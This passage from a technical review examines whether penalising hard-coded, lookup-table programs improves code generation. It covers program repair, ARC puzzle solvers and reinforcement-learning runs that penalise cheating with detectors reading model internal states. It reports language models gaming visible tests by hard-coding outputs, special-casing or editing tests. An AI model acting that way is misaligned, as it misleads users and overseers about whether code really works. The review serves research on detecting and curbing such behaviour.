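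Padhi and colleagues also proved that, for any learning method and any number of examples, a sufficiently rich language contains a problem the method can't solve without more examples. Python is far richer than any of their languages. They addressed this by searching several languages at once, which keeps the benefit of the small ones and can still solve problems that need a larger one. In their experiments, a wrong candidate only wasted time because a checker eventually caught it, but a language model judged on three examples has no such checker.

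Automated program repair is the closest precedent for penalising hard-coding. A repair tool searches for an edit that makes a faulty program pass its tests, and one such edit recognises the failing test and returns its expected output. *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair* (Tan, Yoshida and colleagues, 2016) banned seven kinds of edit, including inserting early returns, based on wrong patches by two tools, GenProg and SPR. About 7% of SPR's wrong patches inserted a return, while 39% disabled part of the program by adding a condition that is never true.

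On one set of real bugs, the bans cut the number of test-passing patches from SPR from 87 to 54. All 33 removed patches were wrong, but SPR found no correct patches for these bugs with or without the bans, and it still offered a wrong patch for as many bugs as before. On a second set, where correct patches did exist, the number of bugs repaired correctly rose from 12 to 13 for SPR and fell from 3 to 2 for GenProg. *Anti patterns for Java Automated Program Repair Tools* (2020), a follow-up on Java programs, also reports a drop in test-passing patches, from 67 to 29 across 14 bugs. The bans left programmers with fewer bad patches to read, but when a tool could not find the right edit, it mostly made a different wrong one.

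## How can one tell whether a penalty tracks generalisation?

A penalty can remove wrong programs without producing correct ones, as Tan and colleagues found with their bans on repair edits. Saying that a memorisation penalty "works" may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

- *Association*: among programs that pass the visible examples, those with a high memorisation score fail held-out examples more often. Checking this takes a batch of finished programs, their scores and their held-out results.
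- *Selection*: using the score to choose among candidates gives a correct program for more problems. The test is to choose from the same candidates with and without the score.
- *Training*: a model trained with the penalty solves more new problems than one trained without it. This takes at least two training runs.

A penalty associated with generalisation may still select the wrong programs, as the example below shows. Even a penalty that selects well may fail in training, because the model changes what it writes in response. A model that loses reward for literal overlap might learn to look for the rule, or it might learn to write `b2`, the dictionary with shifted values. Training might also help where selection can't. If a model writes only tables for some problem, a filter has no rule-based program to choose, but a penalty during training could lead the model to write something else.

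### Filtering 100 programs

Suppose a model has written 100 programs that pass their visible examples, ten for each of ten problems. A detector flags 20 of them as hard-coded. On unseen inputs, 2 of the flagged programs (10%) and 32 of the other 80 (40%) are correct. Discarding the flagged programs raises the share of correct ones from 34% to 40%.

Whether the user solves more problems depends on how the flagged programs were distributed across problems. Suppose the user submits one randomly chosen passing program per problem. If each problem had two flagged programs, the expected number of problems solved rises from 3.4 to 4.0.

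Now suppose that all 20 flagged programs belong to two problems for which the model never found the rule, so none of the 20 is right. The other eight problems have 80 unflagged programs, of which 34 are right. The filter removes every candidate for the first two problems and does not change the candidates for the other eight.

| Flagged programs | Share correct, before and after | Expected problems solved, before and after |
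|---|---|---|
| Two in every problem | 34% → 40% | 3.4 → 4.0 |
| All in two hopeless problems | 34% → 42.5% | 3.4 → 3.4 |

The useless filter raises the share of correct answers more. It may still have some value, since giving no answer can be better than giving a wrong one that somebody trusts, but it doesn't increase the number of problems solved.

The overall share of right programs can rise even when the filter does harm. Suppose an easy problem, perhaps one like the state abbreviations where a dictionary is a good answer, has 50 passing programs. All 5 flagged programs are right, as are 36 of the other 45. A hard problem also has 50 passing programs, but 4 of the 40 flagged ones are right and none of the other 10 are. Removing the flagged programs raises the overall share from 45% to 65%, yet the chance that a random pick is right falls from 82% to 80% on the easy problem and from 8%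 to zero on the hard one. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

### Why compare passing programs for the same problem?

Running the visible examples already rules out any program that fails one, so a score that mostly identifies such programs adds little. Khalifa and colleagues calculate their cheating rate only over passing programs for a related reason. If they counted every attempt, a model that failed all the visible tests would have a cheating rate of zero, even though its results would not show whether it tends to cheat.

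*Enhancing LLM-Based Code Generation with Complexity Metrics* (2025) applies neither restriction. It reports that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 wrote longer code when they failed, both in lines and in Halstead length (the total number of operators and operands). Hard problems need longer programs and also cause more failures, so this correlation would appear even if length didn't help in choosing between two programs for the same problem.

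The same difficulty affects the best figures on hard-coding. Of the 16,490 read-only programs that Jiang and colleagues' judge first classed as passing by a shortcut, only 150 also passed the hidden tests. Removing all 16,490 would raise the share of correct programs from about 40% to 66%. The association is very strong, but the judge was given the hidden-test results before it chose a label, so a failure may have influenced some of the labels. The figures also pool all the problems.

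Their test set gives some idea of how much the pooling matters. On 73 read-only problems, at least one shortcut passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. The model produced both a passing shortcut and a passing honest program on only 51 problems. So on at least 22 of the 73, a perfect filter would leave nothing to submit, as in the hopeless case above. On the 51, it could change which program is submitted, but Jiang and colleagues don't report how often the new one would be correct.

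A natural measure of association is the within-problem AUC among passing programs, with failure on held-out tests as the label. The AUC of 0.983 for the literal features used the judge's verdict as the label instead. If most wrong programs were honest mistakes, a detector could match the judge's verdicts almost perfectly and still do little better than chance at finding wrong programs.

### How much is left to gain?

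A score can only improve on what remains after the visible examples have removed many wrong programs. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples*, had language models write 700 programs for 70 tasks and ran each on about 100 inputs. Most programs were either completely right or completely wrong. If, for example, 45% of programs are always right, 45% are always wrong, and 10% are right half the time, then about 97% of those that pass three tests are always right. Even the best possible filter could then add only about three percentage points.

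This reasoning treats every test as a fair coin toss. That is reasonable for inputs the model hasn't seen, but a lookup table is certain to pass the visible examples, however badly it does on others. We therefore have to measure what share of the programs that pass visible tests are correct, and that share varies widely. *Iterative Genetic Improvement* (2022) tested six search methods on 200 list-processing tasks, and between 82% and 96% of the programs that fitted the examples also passed 100 new ones. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), a language model revised patches that had failed a set of generated tests. After revision, 22 of them passed those tests, but 14 of these failed the hidden tests.

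The list-processing results also include a misleading percentage. The method with the highest share of correct programs, 95.8%, fitted the examples on only 24 tasks, and 23 of its programs were correct. Another method had a slightly lower share, 94.3%, but produced 133 correct programs.

### What should a study control for?

A study that claims better selection or better training needs at least these five controls.

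1. *Change only the penalty.* The comparison system should have the same prompts, examples and selection procedure, with the penalty weight set to zero. A version that penalises length alone would show whether overlap adds anything. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, show why this matters. Their method weights candidate programs by a language model's probability and also asks for the correct outputs on well-chosen extra inputs. It raised accuracy by up to 22 points on a Python benchmark called CodeARC, but they had to run separate controls to find that both the choice of inputs and the weights contributed.

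2. *Give both systems the same number of attempts.* A system that samples again whenever its filter rejects everything has had extra chances. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, ten attempts include a right one 65% of the time, and fifteen do so 79% of the time.

3. *Keep the held-out tests away from the detector.* The researchers should set its threshold on one group of problems and measure the result on another. Anyone who labels programs as hard-coded should do so without knowing which ones failed.

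4. *Use enough problems.* A thousand programs for ten problems still say little about an eleventh. If the penalty newly solves a share g of N problems and loses a share l, the 95% margin of error on the net gain is roughly

   1.96 × √((g + l − (g − l)²) / N)

If 5% of problems are gained and 2% are lost, the net gain is 3 percentage points. With 100 problems, the margin of error is about 5 points, so the gain could easily be chance. It takes about 300 problems to reduce the margin to 3 points.

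5. *Count honest failures and empty answers separately.* Memorisation can disappear because the model has stopped solving anything. In one set of ten training runs, Jiang and colleagues found no cheating passes at step 360, but 90% of the attempts on held-out problems contained no program at all. When Khalifa and colleagues added a strict ban on editing tests to the training prompt, cheating fell below 20% and the share of puzzles really solved fell to zero.

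A difference in averages is also not enough for selection, because the user normally submits one program. Chan and Cotterell prove that their own method, given informative questions, returns the wrong behaviour exactly when some wrong behaviour fits all the answers and started with a higher probability than the right one. A memorisation score used to pick a single program has the same weakness. It can rank the right program above nine lookup tables and still fail if a prime test like (d) scores better than the right program.

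### Does anything in the text predict held-out success?

The closest direct test concerns program size and uses programs from an automated search rather than a language model. Rosin (2018), in *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs*, searched for programs of up to 32 simple machine instructions that fitted up to 200 examples. Once a program passed them all, the search continued for shorter versions. Rosin then ran the programs on a much larger set of new examples and averaged the results over 18 tasks.

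| Programs that passed every training example | Passed every new example |
|---|---|
| All those found along the way | 79.9% |
| The last, simplified program from each run | 84.3% |
| Only the runs that reached the smallest size | 100.0% |

Rosin calculated the percentages separately for each task, so easy tasks with short solutions can't explain the pattern. The simplified programs did worse on only one of the 18 tasks. However, the perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because on three tasks it comes from a single run. One of these tasks was fast sorting, where no program passed the new examples within the original time limit, and Rosin counted a success only after choosing a looser limit. We also can't learn much about lookup tables from these results, because 32 instructions leave no room to store 200 examples.

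Researchers in automated program repair have tested whether many features together can identify code that fails to generalise. *Automated Classification of Overfitting Patches with Statically Extracted Code Features* (2019) presents ODS, a classifier meant to recognise overfitting patches, which pass the tests but are wrong. Its features include 150 that describe the code in and around a patch, such as variables and operators. ODS did better than PatchSim, a method that has to run tests. But its data combined 8,299 overfitting patches with 2,003 patches written by people, so it may have learned partly to tell human-written code from machine-generated code.

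For programs written by language models, the evidence on length is weaker and mixed. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), models wrote programs to predict what a person or a software agent would do next, and shorter programs were associated with more accurate predictions. These results are averages for different numbers of generated candidates, so generating more candidates could have both shortened the programs and improved the predictions.

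*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that wrong programs can be shorter than correct ones. It edited correct programs for grid puzzles until they reproduced wrong answers that people and models had given. The edited programs averaged 5.8% shorter than a 7-line original and 15.7% shorter than a 28-line one. In one puzzle, the correct rule tries all eight rotations and reflections of a pattern to find the one that fits its surroundings. Two of the wrong answers came from always using the same rotation or reflection, which made fourteen lines of the original unnecessary. The paper compared wrong programs with the correct one, rather than comparing programs that all fit the visible examples, but a length penalty would favour this kind of mistake whenever the wrong program did fit those examples.

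Length was also poor at identifying hard-coded programs. Among Jiang and colleagues' passing read-only programs, the length of the model's last response had a within-problem AUC of 0.622 against the judge's labels, far below the AUCs of the literal features.

A memorisation penalty assumes that overlap or length predicts held-out success among a language model's passing programs for the same problem, but no published study seems to isolate this relationship. Jiang and colleagues have released their programs and hidden tests, so somebody could check it fairly easily. Computing the AUC twice, once for all passing programs and once without those that the judge classed as shortcuts, would show whether the score also detects honest mistakes. The prompt in that dataset invited hard-coding, though, so the association would probably look stronger there than in ordinary use.

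## Does filtering or down-weighting hard-coded programs help when choosing among candidates?

Systems that solve ARC puzzles often generate thousands of candidate programs per puzzle, and some developers remove or down-weight the hard-coded ones. None of the developers discussed here has published a comparison that changes only that step, so the evidence on whether it helps is mostly indirect.

### Sampling programs and voting on the answer

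An ARC puzzle has two to ten visible pairs of grids, with each grid up to 30 × 30 cells, plus one or more test inputs whose outputs are hidden. The solver may submit two answers and gets credit if either is right. With so few visible pairs, the Occam bound guarantees nothing, so the solver needs another way to choose among the programs that fit them.

Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, describe a system called SOAR, which works roughly like this:

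1. A language model sees the visible pairs and the test input, and writes 3,000 Python programs.
2. A script runs the programs on the visible pairs. The model then gets some of them back with their wrong outputs marked, and writes 3,000 attempted repairs.
3. The script runs all 6,000 programs on the test input and groups them by the grid they produce.
4. Each group gets a score that depends on its size and on how many visible pairs its programs get right. The script submits the two grids with the highest scores.

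Pourcel and colleagues then fine-tune the model on its own programs and repeat the search. They also use failed programs, replacing each puzzle's outputs with the ones the program produced so that the program correctly solves the new puzzle.

Five open models each solved between 14% and 26% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 before fine-tuning, and between 36% and 46% after it. Pooling the programs from all five raised the share solved to 52%.

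### Removing stored grids

Some of SOAR's programs were lookup tables keyed by the size of the input grid. One example in an appendix covers four sizes, returning one stored grid if the input is 13 × 13, another if it is 17 × 12, and so on. For any other size, it returns the input unchanged. Pourcel and colleagues warn that such programs can badly distort the vote, and they propose a simple filter that runs each program and checks whether any grid it outputs also appears in its code.

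This filter checks for output overlap by matching whole grids, so it avoids the false alarms that single colour digits would cause. In another of their examples, the puzzle replaces each colour with a fixed partner, so 3 becomes 4, 1 becomes 5 and 2 becomes 6. A failed program stored the complete visible grids in a dictionary. A correct program could also use a dictionary, but it would pair colours instead of grids, so the filter would keep it.

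When several programs do equally well on the visible pairs, SOAR also tends to choose those with fewer characters as training data. The reason was speed, because models fine-tuned on long programs wrote long programs and took longer to run. Pourcel and colleagues say this did not reduce accuracy, but they give no figures, and they did not test the system without the filter. The 52% is therefore not evidence that either the filter or the preference for short programs helps.

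Their results show that better selection could have solved at most 21 more of the 400 puzzles. At least one program produced the right output for 229 puzzles (57.25%), and 208 were solved, a gap of 5.25 percentage points. On the training puzzles, the average gap for the individual models was larger, at 9.5 percentage points.

### When do lookup tables win a vote?

Voting on the candidates' outputs might make a filter unnecessary. General programs that implement the same rule agree on every input, while a lookup table has no stored answer for an unseen input. If each table returned a different output, none of those outputs would get many votes.

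Whether that happens depends on what the tables return for inputs they don't list. In the running example, every dictionary like (b) that falls back on 0 returns 0 for the input 4, so twenty of them would give 0 twenty votes. Disguised tables like (c) would split their votes among different outputs, because the output 17 − 6k changes with the multiplier k.

Two arbitrary ARC grids almost never match by chance, since even a 3 × 3 grid can be coloured in a billion ways. But lookup tables can still give the same output because there are only a few natural defaults. The obvious one is to return the input unchanged, as the size-based table does. Tables keyed by size also agree if the test input has the same size as a visible one, because they return the same stored grid.

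The scoring formula also matters, and Pourcel and colleagues give two. In the main text, a grid's score is the sum of its programs' accuracies on the visible pairs. In the appendix, it is the number of programs plus 1,000 times their accuracy. The following example uses an invented puzzle with three visible pairs.

| Programs | Number | Visible pairs right | Sum of accuracies | Number + 1,000 × accuracy |
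|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right rule | 6 | 3 of 3 | 6 | 1,006 |
| Tables that return the input unchanged | 20 | 3 of 3 | 20 | 1,020 |
| Wrong rule | 33 | 2 of 3 | 22 | 700 |

Under the sum, the script fails because it submits the wrong rule's grid and the unchanged input. Removing the tables moves the right grid into second place, so the script solves the puzzle. Under the appendix formula, the right grid is already in second place, so removing the tables makes no difference. If the twenty tables returned twenty different grids, each would score only 1 (or 1,001), and the script would submit the right grid under both formulas.

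The appendix formula also has a weakness, because it can favour a lookup table when no general program passes all three pairs. A single table then still scores 1,001, which is higher than the score for 300 programs that agree with one another and get two pairs right.

Lookup tables can also do harm before the vote. To save computation, SOAR stops generating programs for a puzzle once 100 pass every visible input-output pair. On a hard puzzle, those 100 could be mostly tables, and the search would end before the model found the rule.

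### Down-weighting instead of removing

Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes two developers' attempt to extend SOAR to ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles. It reports that roughly 5–20% of the programs they generated had hard-coded output grids. Many of these passed all the visible pairs but typically failed on the test input.

The Trelis developers found SOAR's filter too simple. Some programs stored their outputs in separate blocks of code, which a pattern search for a complete grid would miss, and the developers came to see hard-coding as a matter of degree. They briefly tried language models and embedding models as detectors and found neither useful. This differs from the good results Gabor and colleagues got with model judges on contest problems, but Trelis describes only a quick test and doesn't name the models.

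Lewis Hemens, one of the developers, then built a small classifier based on features of the code. The notes describe its precision and recall as "reasonable" but don't include the figures or the features. The developers used it to down-weight hard-coded programs in both the training data and the vote. They didn't remove these programs entirely, because some gave correct answers. That could happen, for instance, if every output in a puzzle contains the same fixed pattern, so that storing the pattern is part of the rule.

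If every passing program for a puzzle is a lookup table, down-weighting the tables leaves their order unchanged, whereas removing them leaves no passing program to submit. Down-weighting can still change the result when tables would otherwise outvote the correct rule. In the invented puzzle, counting each table as a fifth of a vote cuts their total from 20 to 4, below the correct rule's 6 votes.

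Trelis reports no gain from the classifier and says that its developers probably spent too much time on the problem. Their best score on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles was 1.67%, from a compressed version of one of SOAR's own models. The main obstacle was a lack of correct programs. Even after sampling from the strongest models they used, they had a fully correct program for only 8 of the 120 public evaluation puzzles. No filter could have helped with the other 112, so these results are weak evidence on whether filtering works when correct programs are available.

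### A small bonus for simplicity

By February 2026, stronger models had made correct programs much easier to find. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) describes a system from an AI company that repeatedly asks a language model to improve or combine earlier programs. Each program gets a fitness score, and programs with higher scores are more likely to be the starting point for new ones. At the end, the system submits the two highest-scoring distinct outputs. The score has three parts:

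- *Correctness* (90%) measures how closely the program's outputs match the visible outputs, with a bonus for a perfect grid.
- *Transfer* (7%) is a reasoning model's estimate of how well the program will handle the test inputs.
- *Simplicity* (3%) is higher for shorter programs with fewer constants and fewer hard-coded colours.

The simplicity part of the score is mainly a tie-breaker. Two programs that pass every visible pair both get the full 0.90 for correctness, so the other parts decide between them. Simplicity can separate them by at most 0.03, and a difference of 0.43 in their transfer scores is enough to cancel that. If correctness is averaged over three visible pairs, one wrong cell in one grid also lowers the score by about 0.03.

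It can still catch some mistakes that a search for stored grids would miss. In one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, all three visible inputs have a red dividing line, but the test inputs have a yellow line and a green one. A program that looks for red passes every visible pair and fails on the test inputs. Like the prime test (d), this program stores no examples and relies on a coincidence in the visible inputs, but here the coincidence appears in the code as a hard-coded colour. However, the same count also penalises a correct program that has to paint something yellow.

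Imbue says that among programs that pass the visible pairs, the simpler ones are "slightly" more likely to be right on the test inputs. This is the most direct claim of association for ARC programs written by language models. However, Imbue gives no numbers and doesn't say whether it compared programs for the same puzzle. If it didn't, easy puzzles with short solutions could explain the difference.

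The full system raised the open model Kimi K2.5 from 12.1% to 34.0% on the public puzzles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 88.1% to 95.1%. These gains come from the system as a whole, including up to 16 rounds of rewriting with detailed feedback. Imbue did not test the system without the simplicity score, but that score has a weight of 3% and probably accounts for little of the improvement.

With the best models, ARC-AGI-2 now leaves little room to measure the effects of filtering. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the private puzzles. According to Imbue, another developer, Confluence Lab, had reported 97.9% on the public puzzles by early 2026. An experiment would need harder puzzles or weaker models.

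### Choosing by answers on unseen inputs

The best-measured improvements in selection come from a method that doesn't use the program's text. In *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction*, Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025) assume that the user already has the new inputs but not their outputs, as in a spreadsheet with only the first rows filled in. Their system, SYNTRA, keeps the programs that pass the visible examples, runs them on the new inputs and merges programs that give the same outputs on all of them. It then has a language model choose the most plausible of the candidate outputs for one new input, and discards every program that gave a different output. It repeats this step until one set of outputs is left.

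In the running example, the model would see the four programs' outputs for the new input 4, which are 17, 0, 11 and 16. Choosing 17 would eliminate both tables and the prime test. However, the prime test would be harder to reject than a program that outputs 0, because its answer of 16 is more plausible.

In the visible example for one of the real tasks, the input is "ILP 2009, Leuven, Belgium, July 02-04, 2009" and the output is "Belgium". For a new input containing "Corvallis, OR, USA", the programs returned "OR", "USA" or nothing. The model chose "USA", which cut the six remaining sets of outputs to two.

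Lee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing among candidates on tasks where some candidates were right and others wrong. Each task had one visible example. The table gives the percentage of tasks where the chosen candidate got every new output right, with GPT-4.1 as the model that judges outputs.

| Method | String editing | Python exercises | 1D-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passing program | 66.6 | 70.6 | 24.0 |
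| Random choice after merging identical outputs | 37.6 | 43.4 | – |
| GPT-4.1 answers directly, without programs | 85.7 | 59.7 | 41.9 |
| SYNTRA, random order of inputs | 93.3 | 84.6 | 71.8 |
| SYNTRA, most informative input first | 93.3 | 85.9 | 71.8 |

1D-ARC is a simplified version of ARC that uses single rows of cells. Choosing informative inputs hardly changed accuracy, but it reduced calls to GPT-4.1 from 198 to 164 on the Python exercises.

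SYNTRA did better than the programs alone or GPT-4.1 alone. Some of the gain comes from judging the programs with a stronger model than the one that wrote them. But on string editing, where GPT-4o mini wrote the programs, it also judged them as well as GPT-4.1 did. Lee and colleagues also held back ten inputs per Python exercise from SYNTRA. Accuracy on those inputs generally rose as SYNTRA was given more of the other inputs, so the chosen programs generalised better.

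The method fails when nothing in the data makes one answer more plausible. In one task, "worCiqshrbrgrplzaaBirqvwic" becomes "wor", which could be the first three letters or everything before the first capital. For a new string beginning "htvpAsgr", the model chose "htv", but the right answer was "htvp".

In the first two rows of the table, picking a random program did much better than picking a random distinct set of outputs, which means that right programs agree with one another more than wrong ones do. Voting helped little, even though this agreement should favour it. On the full set of 1D-ARC tasks, a random passing program was right 25.0% of the time, a majority vote 28.9% and SYNTRA 38.9%. On string editing, the three figures were 76.9%, 77.5% and 82.5%. On the Python exercises, voting did slightly worse than a random pick, at 55.7% against 56.9%.

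So on at least a tenth of the 1D-ARC tasks, the right answer was among the candidates but lost the vote. Several wrong programs must often have produced the same wrong answer. Lee and colleagues do not report how many of the wrong programs were lookup tables, so voting may still discard most lookup tables while letting through wrong rules that several programs share.

Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, saw that second problem in their own system, which generates five programs per puzzle with the open model DeepSeek V3.2. The programs frequently converged on the same wrong rule. In one puzzle, all five used an arithmetic rule that fitted every visible pair, but the right rule was geometric. A check for stored grids would presumably have passed all five, and a vote would have unanimously chosen the wrong answer.

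Moghe and Chin ignore how many programs produced each output, so that such errors don't crowd out a better answer. They rank programs by the number of visible pairs they get right, merge those with the same test output, and submit the top two. This method solved 57.5% of the 400 public puzzles, about 95% of the best score possible from choosing among the five programs, so a better filter could add perhaps three percentage points. Letting the model look for new patterns when its programs failed raised the score to 67.25% and the cost per puzzle from $0.25 to $0.62.

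### Rejecting hard-coded answers and trying again

A developer can also respond to a hard-coded program by asking the model for another one. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Once Upon an Input*, using single questions without any visible examples. The model may write a program to work out its answer, and the program is hard-coded if it just contains an answer the model has already reached. For a question about an image, one program set two counts to 2 and 1 after some reasoning in the comments, and returned 3, but the right answer was 1.

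With a standard prompt, over half of the programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote for algorithmic tasks were hard-coded. Stein and colleagues' system, PIPS, first asks the model whether a program suits the question. If so, the model records the relevant facts as structured data, then writes a function that takes them as input. A checker looks for hard-coded answers, bugs and wrong output types, and sends the program back with comments if it finds any.

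PIPS fixed hard-coded answers in 1,138 cases, and accuracy on those questions rose by 5.2 percentage points, the smallest gain of any type of repair. Fixing syntax errors raised accuracy by 20.0 points on 200 questions, and fixing wrong output types raised it by 16.8 points on 297. Rejecting hard-coded answers can't account for all of the 5.2-point gain, because the repaired programs also benefited from the structured data and the other checks.

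An ablation has the same difficulty. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, adding the checker and its rewrites raised the score from 12.9% to 18.3%, but the checker applied all its criteria together. (The score is a harmonic mean, which depends heavily on the worst tasks. Scores of 10% and 90% on two tasks would average 18%.)

On individual tasks, fewer hard-coded answers did not always mean more correct ones, as these four examples for Gemini 2.0 Flash show.

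| Task | Programs that compute the answer, standard prompt → PIPS | Accuracy, standard prompt → PIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking shuffled objects | 35.6% → 98.1% | 2.5% → 18.8% |
| Boolean expressions | 65.6% → 86.2% | 21.9% → 45.6% |
| Spatial reasoning | 12.5% → 70.6% | 23.7% → 23.1% |
| Bracket sequences | 1.9% → 90.0% | 8.1% → 5.0% |

On eight tasks, the share of programs that computed their answers rose by more than 20 percentage points. Accuracy rose on six of these tasks and fell on the other two, which are in the last rows of the table.

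Requiring real computation did the most harm on questions that don't suit a program, such as recognising sarcasm. On tasks made up mostly of such questions, ordinary step-by-step reasoning scored 19.9%, the standard programming prompt 16.6%, and PIPS 15.1% when it had to write a program every time. The model could not write a useful rule for these questions, so rejecting its hard-coded answer tended to produce a worse one.

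## What happens when hard-coding is penalised during reinforcement learning?

A filter can only choose among programs that a model has already written, but a penalty in the reward can change what the model writes. The usual version subtracts a detector's score from the reward for passing:

reward = R − λψ

R is 1 if the program passes every visible test and 0 otherwise. The detector's score ψ runs from 0 for a program that doesn't look hard-coded to 1 for one that does. Training multiplies ψ by the *penalty weight* λ.

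### How large should the penalty be?

Suppose the detector assigns a score of 0.90 to a hard-coded program that passes and 0.05 to an honest program that fails. The table also includes two honest programs that pass, one of which the detector scores too high.

| Program | ψ | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pass | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Honest pass, scored too high | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.40 | −2.00 |
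| Hard-coded pass | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.80 | −8.00 |
| Honest failure | 0.05 | −0.025 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.50 |

At λ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the hard-coded program still earns more than the honest failure. At λ = 2 it earns less. The two rewards are equal at a weight of about 1.18, and in general hard-coding ranks below honest failure only if

λ > 1 / (ψ of the hard-coded program − ψ of the honest failure)

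The difference between two scores can't exceed 1, so a weight of 1 or less is never enough. Even with a perfect detector, a weight of λ = 1 only produces a tie. Helff and colleagues' renaming check also produces a tie, because a list of trains then scores zero, the same as a wrong rule.

The ranking matters so much because standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Take a group of eight attempts, with one hard-coded pass and seven attempts that fail without hard-coding. At λ = 1, the hard-coded program is only 0.15 ahead, but after the division its advantage is about 2.6, the same as without a penalty. At λ = 2, its advantage is −2.6. In a group like this, the penalty has no effect until λ reaches 1.18, and above that it reverses the training signal.

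Honest passes in the same group make a weak penalty more useful because they raise the average. At λ = 1, one honest pass among the eight attempts raises the average to about 0.10, level with the hard-coded program, and a second puts the hard-coded program below average. At λ = 0.5, it takes four honest passes to put the hard-coded program below average. A weak penalty may therefore work on problems the model often solves and fail on those it never solves.

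If the weight is too large, training discourages programs that may well be correct. At λ = 10, the honest program with a score of 0.30 gets a reward of −2.00, much less than an honest failure. Its reward is higher than the failure's only if λ is below 1/(0.30 − 0.05) = 4, so the weight in this example should lie between 1.18 and 4. If the detector gave some honest passes a score of 0.90, no weight would work.

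### Training Qwen3-8B against a detector

Jiang and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen3-8B on programming-contest problems. The model could not edit the tests, so it could cheat only by hard-coding or special-casing. Each run had 120 steps, and in each step the model made eight attempts at one of 200 problems. Every 20 steps, it also made one attempt at each of 60 held-out problems. The main detector was a small classifier that reads the model's internal states as the model writes code. GPT-5.4 judged which of the passing programs were honest.

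Some runs also included problems with a visible test whose expected output was wrong, which an honest program can't pass. The 60 held-out problems all had correct tests. The table gives averages over the evaluations from step 20 to step 120, first without the penalty and then with it. An honest pass is a program that passes the visible tests without hard-coding, though it may still fail hidden tests.

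| Training problems | λ | Hard-coded share of passing programs | Honest passes, share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tests | 10 | 85.1% → 4.7% | 8.3% → 28.7% |
| Correct tests | 2 | 85.1% → 2.4% | 8.3% → 28.7% |
| Correct tests, model freer to change | 10 | 91.3% → 2.8% | 5.0% → 27.3% |
| Some wrong tests | 10 | 81.6% → 2.7% | 8.2% → 27.4% |
| Some wrong tests | 1 | 81.6% → 29.8% | 8.2% → 23.1% |
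| Some wrong tests | 0.5 | 81.6% → 81.3% | 8.2% → 9.5% |

The strong penalties nearly eliminated hard-coding and the weakest had no effect, much as expected from the arithmetic. The detector's real scores were close to those in the example. At λ = 1, it gave hard-coded passes an average score of 0.89 and failed attempts 0.05, so the reward was 0.11 for hard-coding and −0.05 for failing.

The amount of reward taken away doesn't fully explain the results. Jiang and colleagues also tried a *self-report* detector, which adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed answer "Yes" after the program, then reads the model's internal states at that point. At λ = 0.5, it took less reward away from hard-coded programs than the main detector did, yet it cut their share of passes to 52.5%, which Jiang and colleagues don't explain.

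They tested weights of 1 and below only in runs that included wrong tests. Hard-coding is the only way to pass on problems with wrong tests, so we don't know whether λ = 1 would be enough when all the tests are correct. With more training, runs with the main detector at λ = 1 had stopped hard-coding altogether by steps 260–360, whereas about half of the passing programs in the self-report runs were still hard-coded. But at λ = 0.5, the hard-coded share with the main detector rose to 94.8% in steps 140–240.

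Individual runs varied a lot, so small differences between detectors mean little. For the self-report penalty at λ = 2, the hard-coded share is 15.5% in a table covering eight runs and 2.8% in another covering four.

### Did the penalty improve results on hidden tests?

Each problem also had 12 hidden test cases. At penalty weights of 2 and 10, honest programs that also passed these tests made up 16–17% of attempts on the held-out problems, compared with 3–6% without the penalty. The model had not trained on these problems, so this is good evidence that penalised training produced more programs that work on unseen inputs.

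Training without the penalty had probably made the model much worse, so these results don't show that the penalty taught it to generalise. Before any of this training, Qwen3-8B wrote honest, correct programs in 16,408 of the 101,744 read-only attempts (16.1%) in Jiang and colleagues' dataset. The penalised models seem to have ended up about where they started, although the comparison is rough because the earlier attempts covered a wider range of difficulty. The penalty most likely stopped the model from replacing its honest programs with lookup tables.

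Longer training didn't bring further gains. In runs with an improved version of the main detector at λ = 10, honest passes fell from 30.8% of attempts in steps 20–120 to 19.9% in steps 260–360, although hard-coding remained rare.

The penalty also did not remove honest mistakes. With the main detector, roughly 40% of the honest passes failed a hidden test. These programs are false passes like the prime test (d), and they contain no hard-coding to penalise. Results improved because more programs were honest, with no sign that each honest program was more likely to be right.

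The penalty's benefit is harder to judge because the prompt explicitly allowed hard-coding, which the untrained model had rarely tried under a neutral prompt. Training strengthens what the model already tries, so unpenalised training under a neutral prompt might have done far less damage, leaving less for the penalty to prevent.

However, Khalifa and colleagues found that a cheat could spread even when cheats made up only about 1% of their fine-tuning data. Settling the question would require training runs under the neutral prompt, with and without the penalty. Jiang and colleagues used that prompt only to test their detectors.

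### One visible test and a small length penalty

Jiang and colleagues found a larger difference on hidden tests in a separate experiment. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, on MBPP exercises, showing it one test per exercise and hiding the rest. The reward was 1 for passing the visible test, minus 0.003 per 100 characters of code. Ten runs used only this reward, and ten also subtracted a self-report penalty with λ = 10. These are the averages on 60 evaluation problems after 120 steps.

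| Reward | Passed the visible test | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty only | 68% | 1% |
| Length and self-report penalties | 50% | 29% |

The penalty lowered the visible pass rate and raised the full pass rate, so a developer who looked only at visible tests would have picked the worse models.

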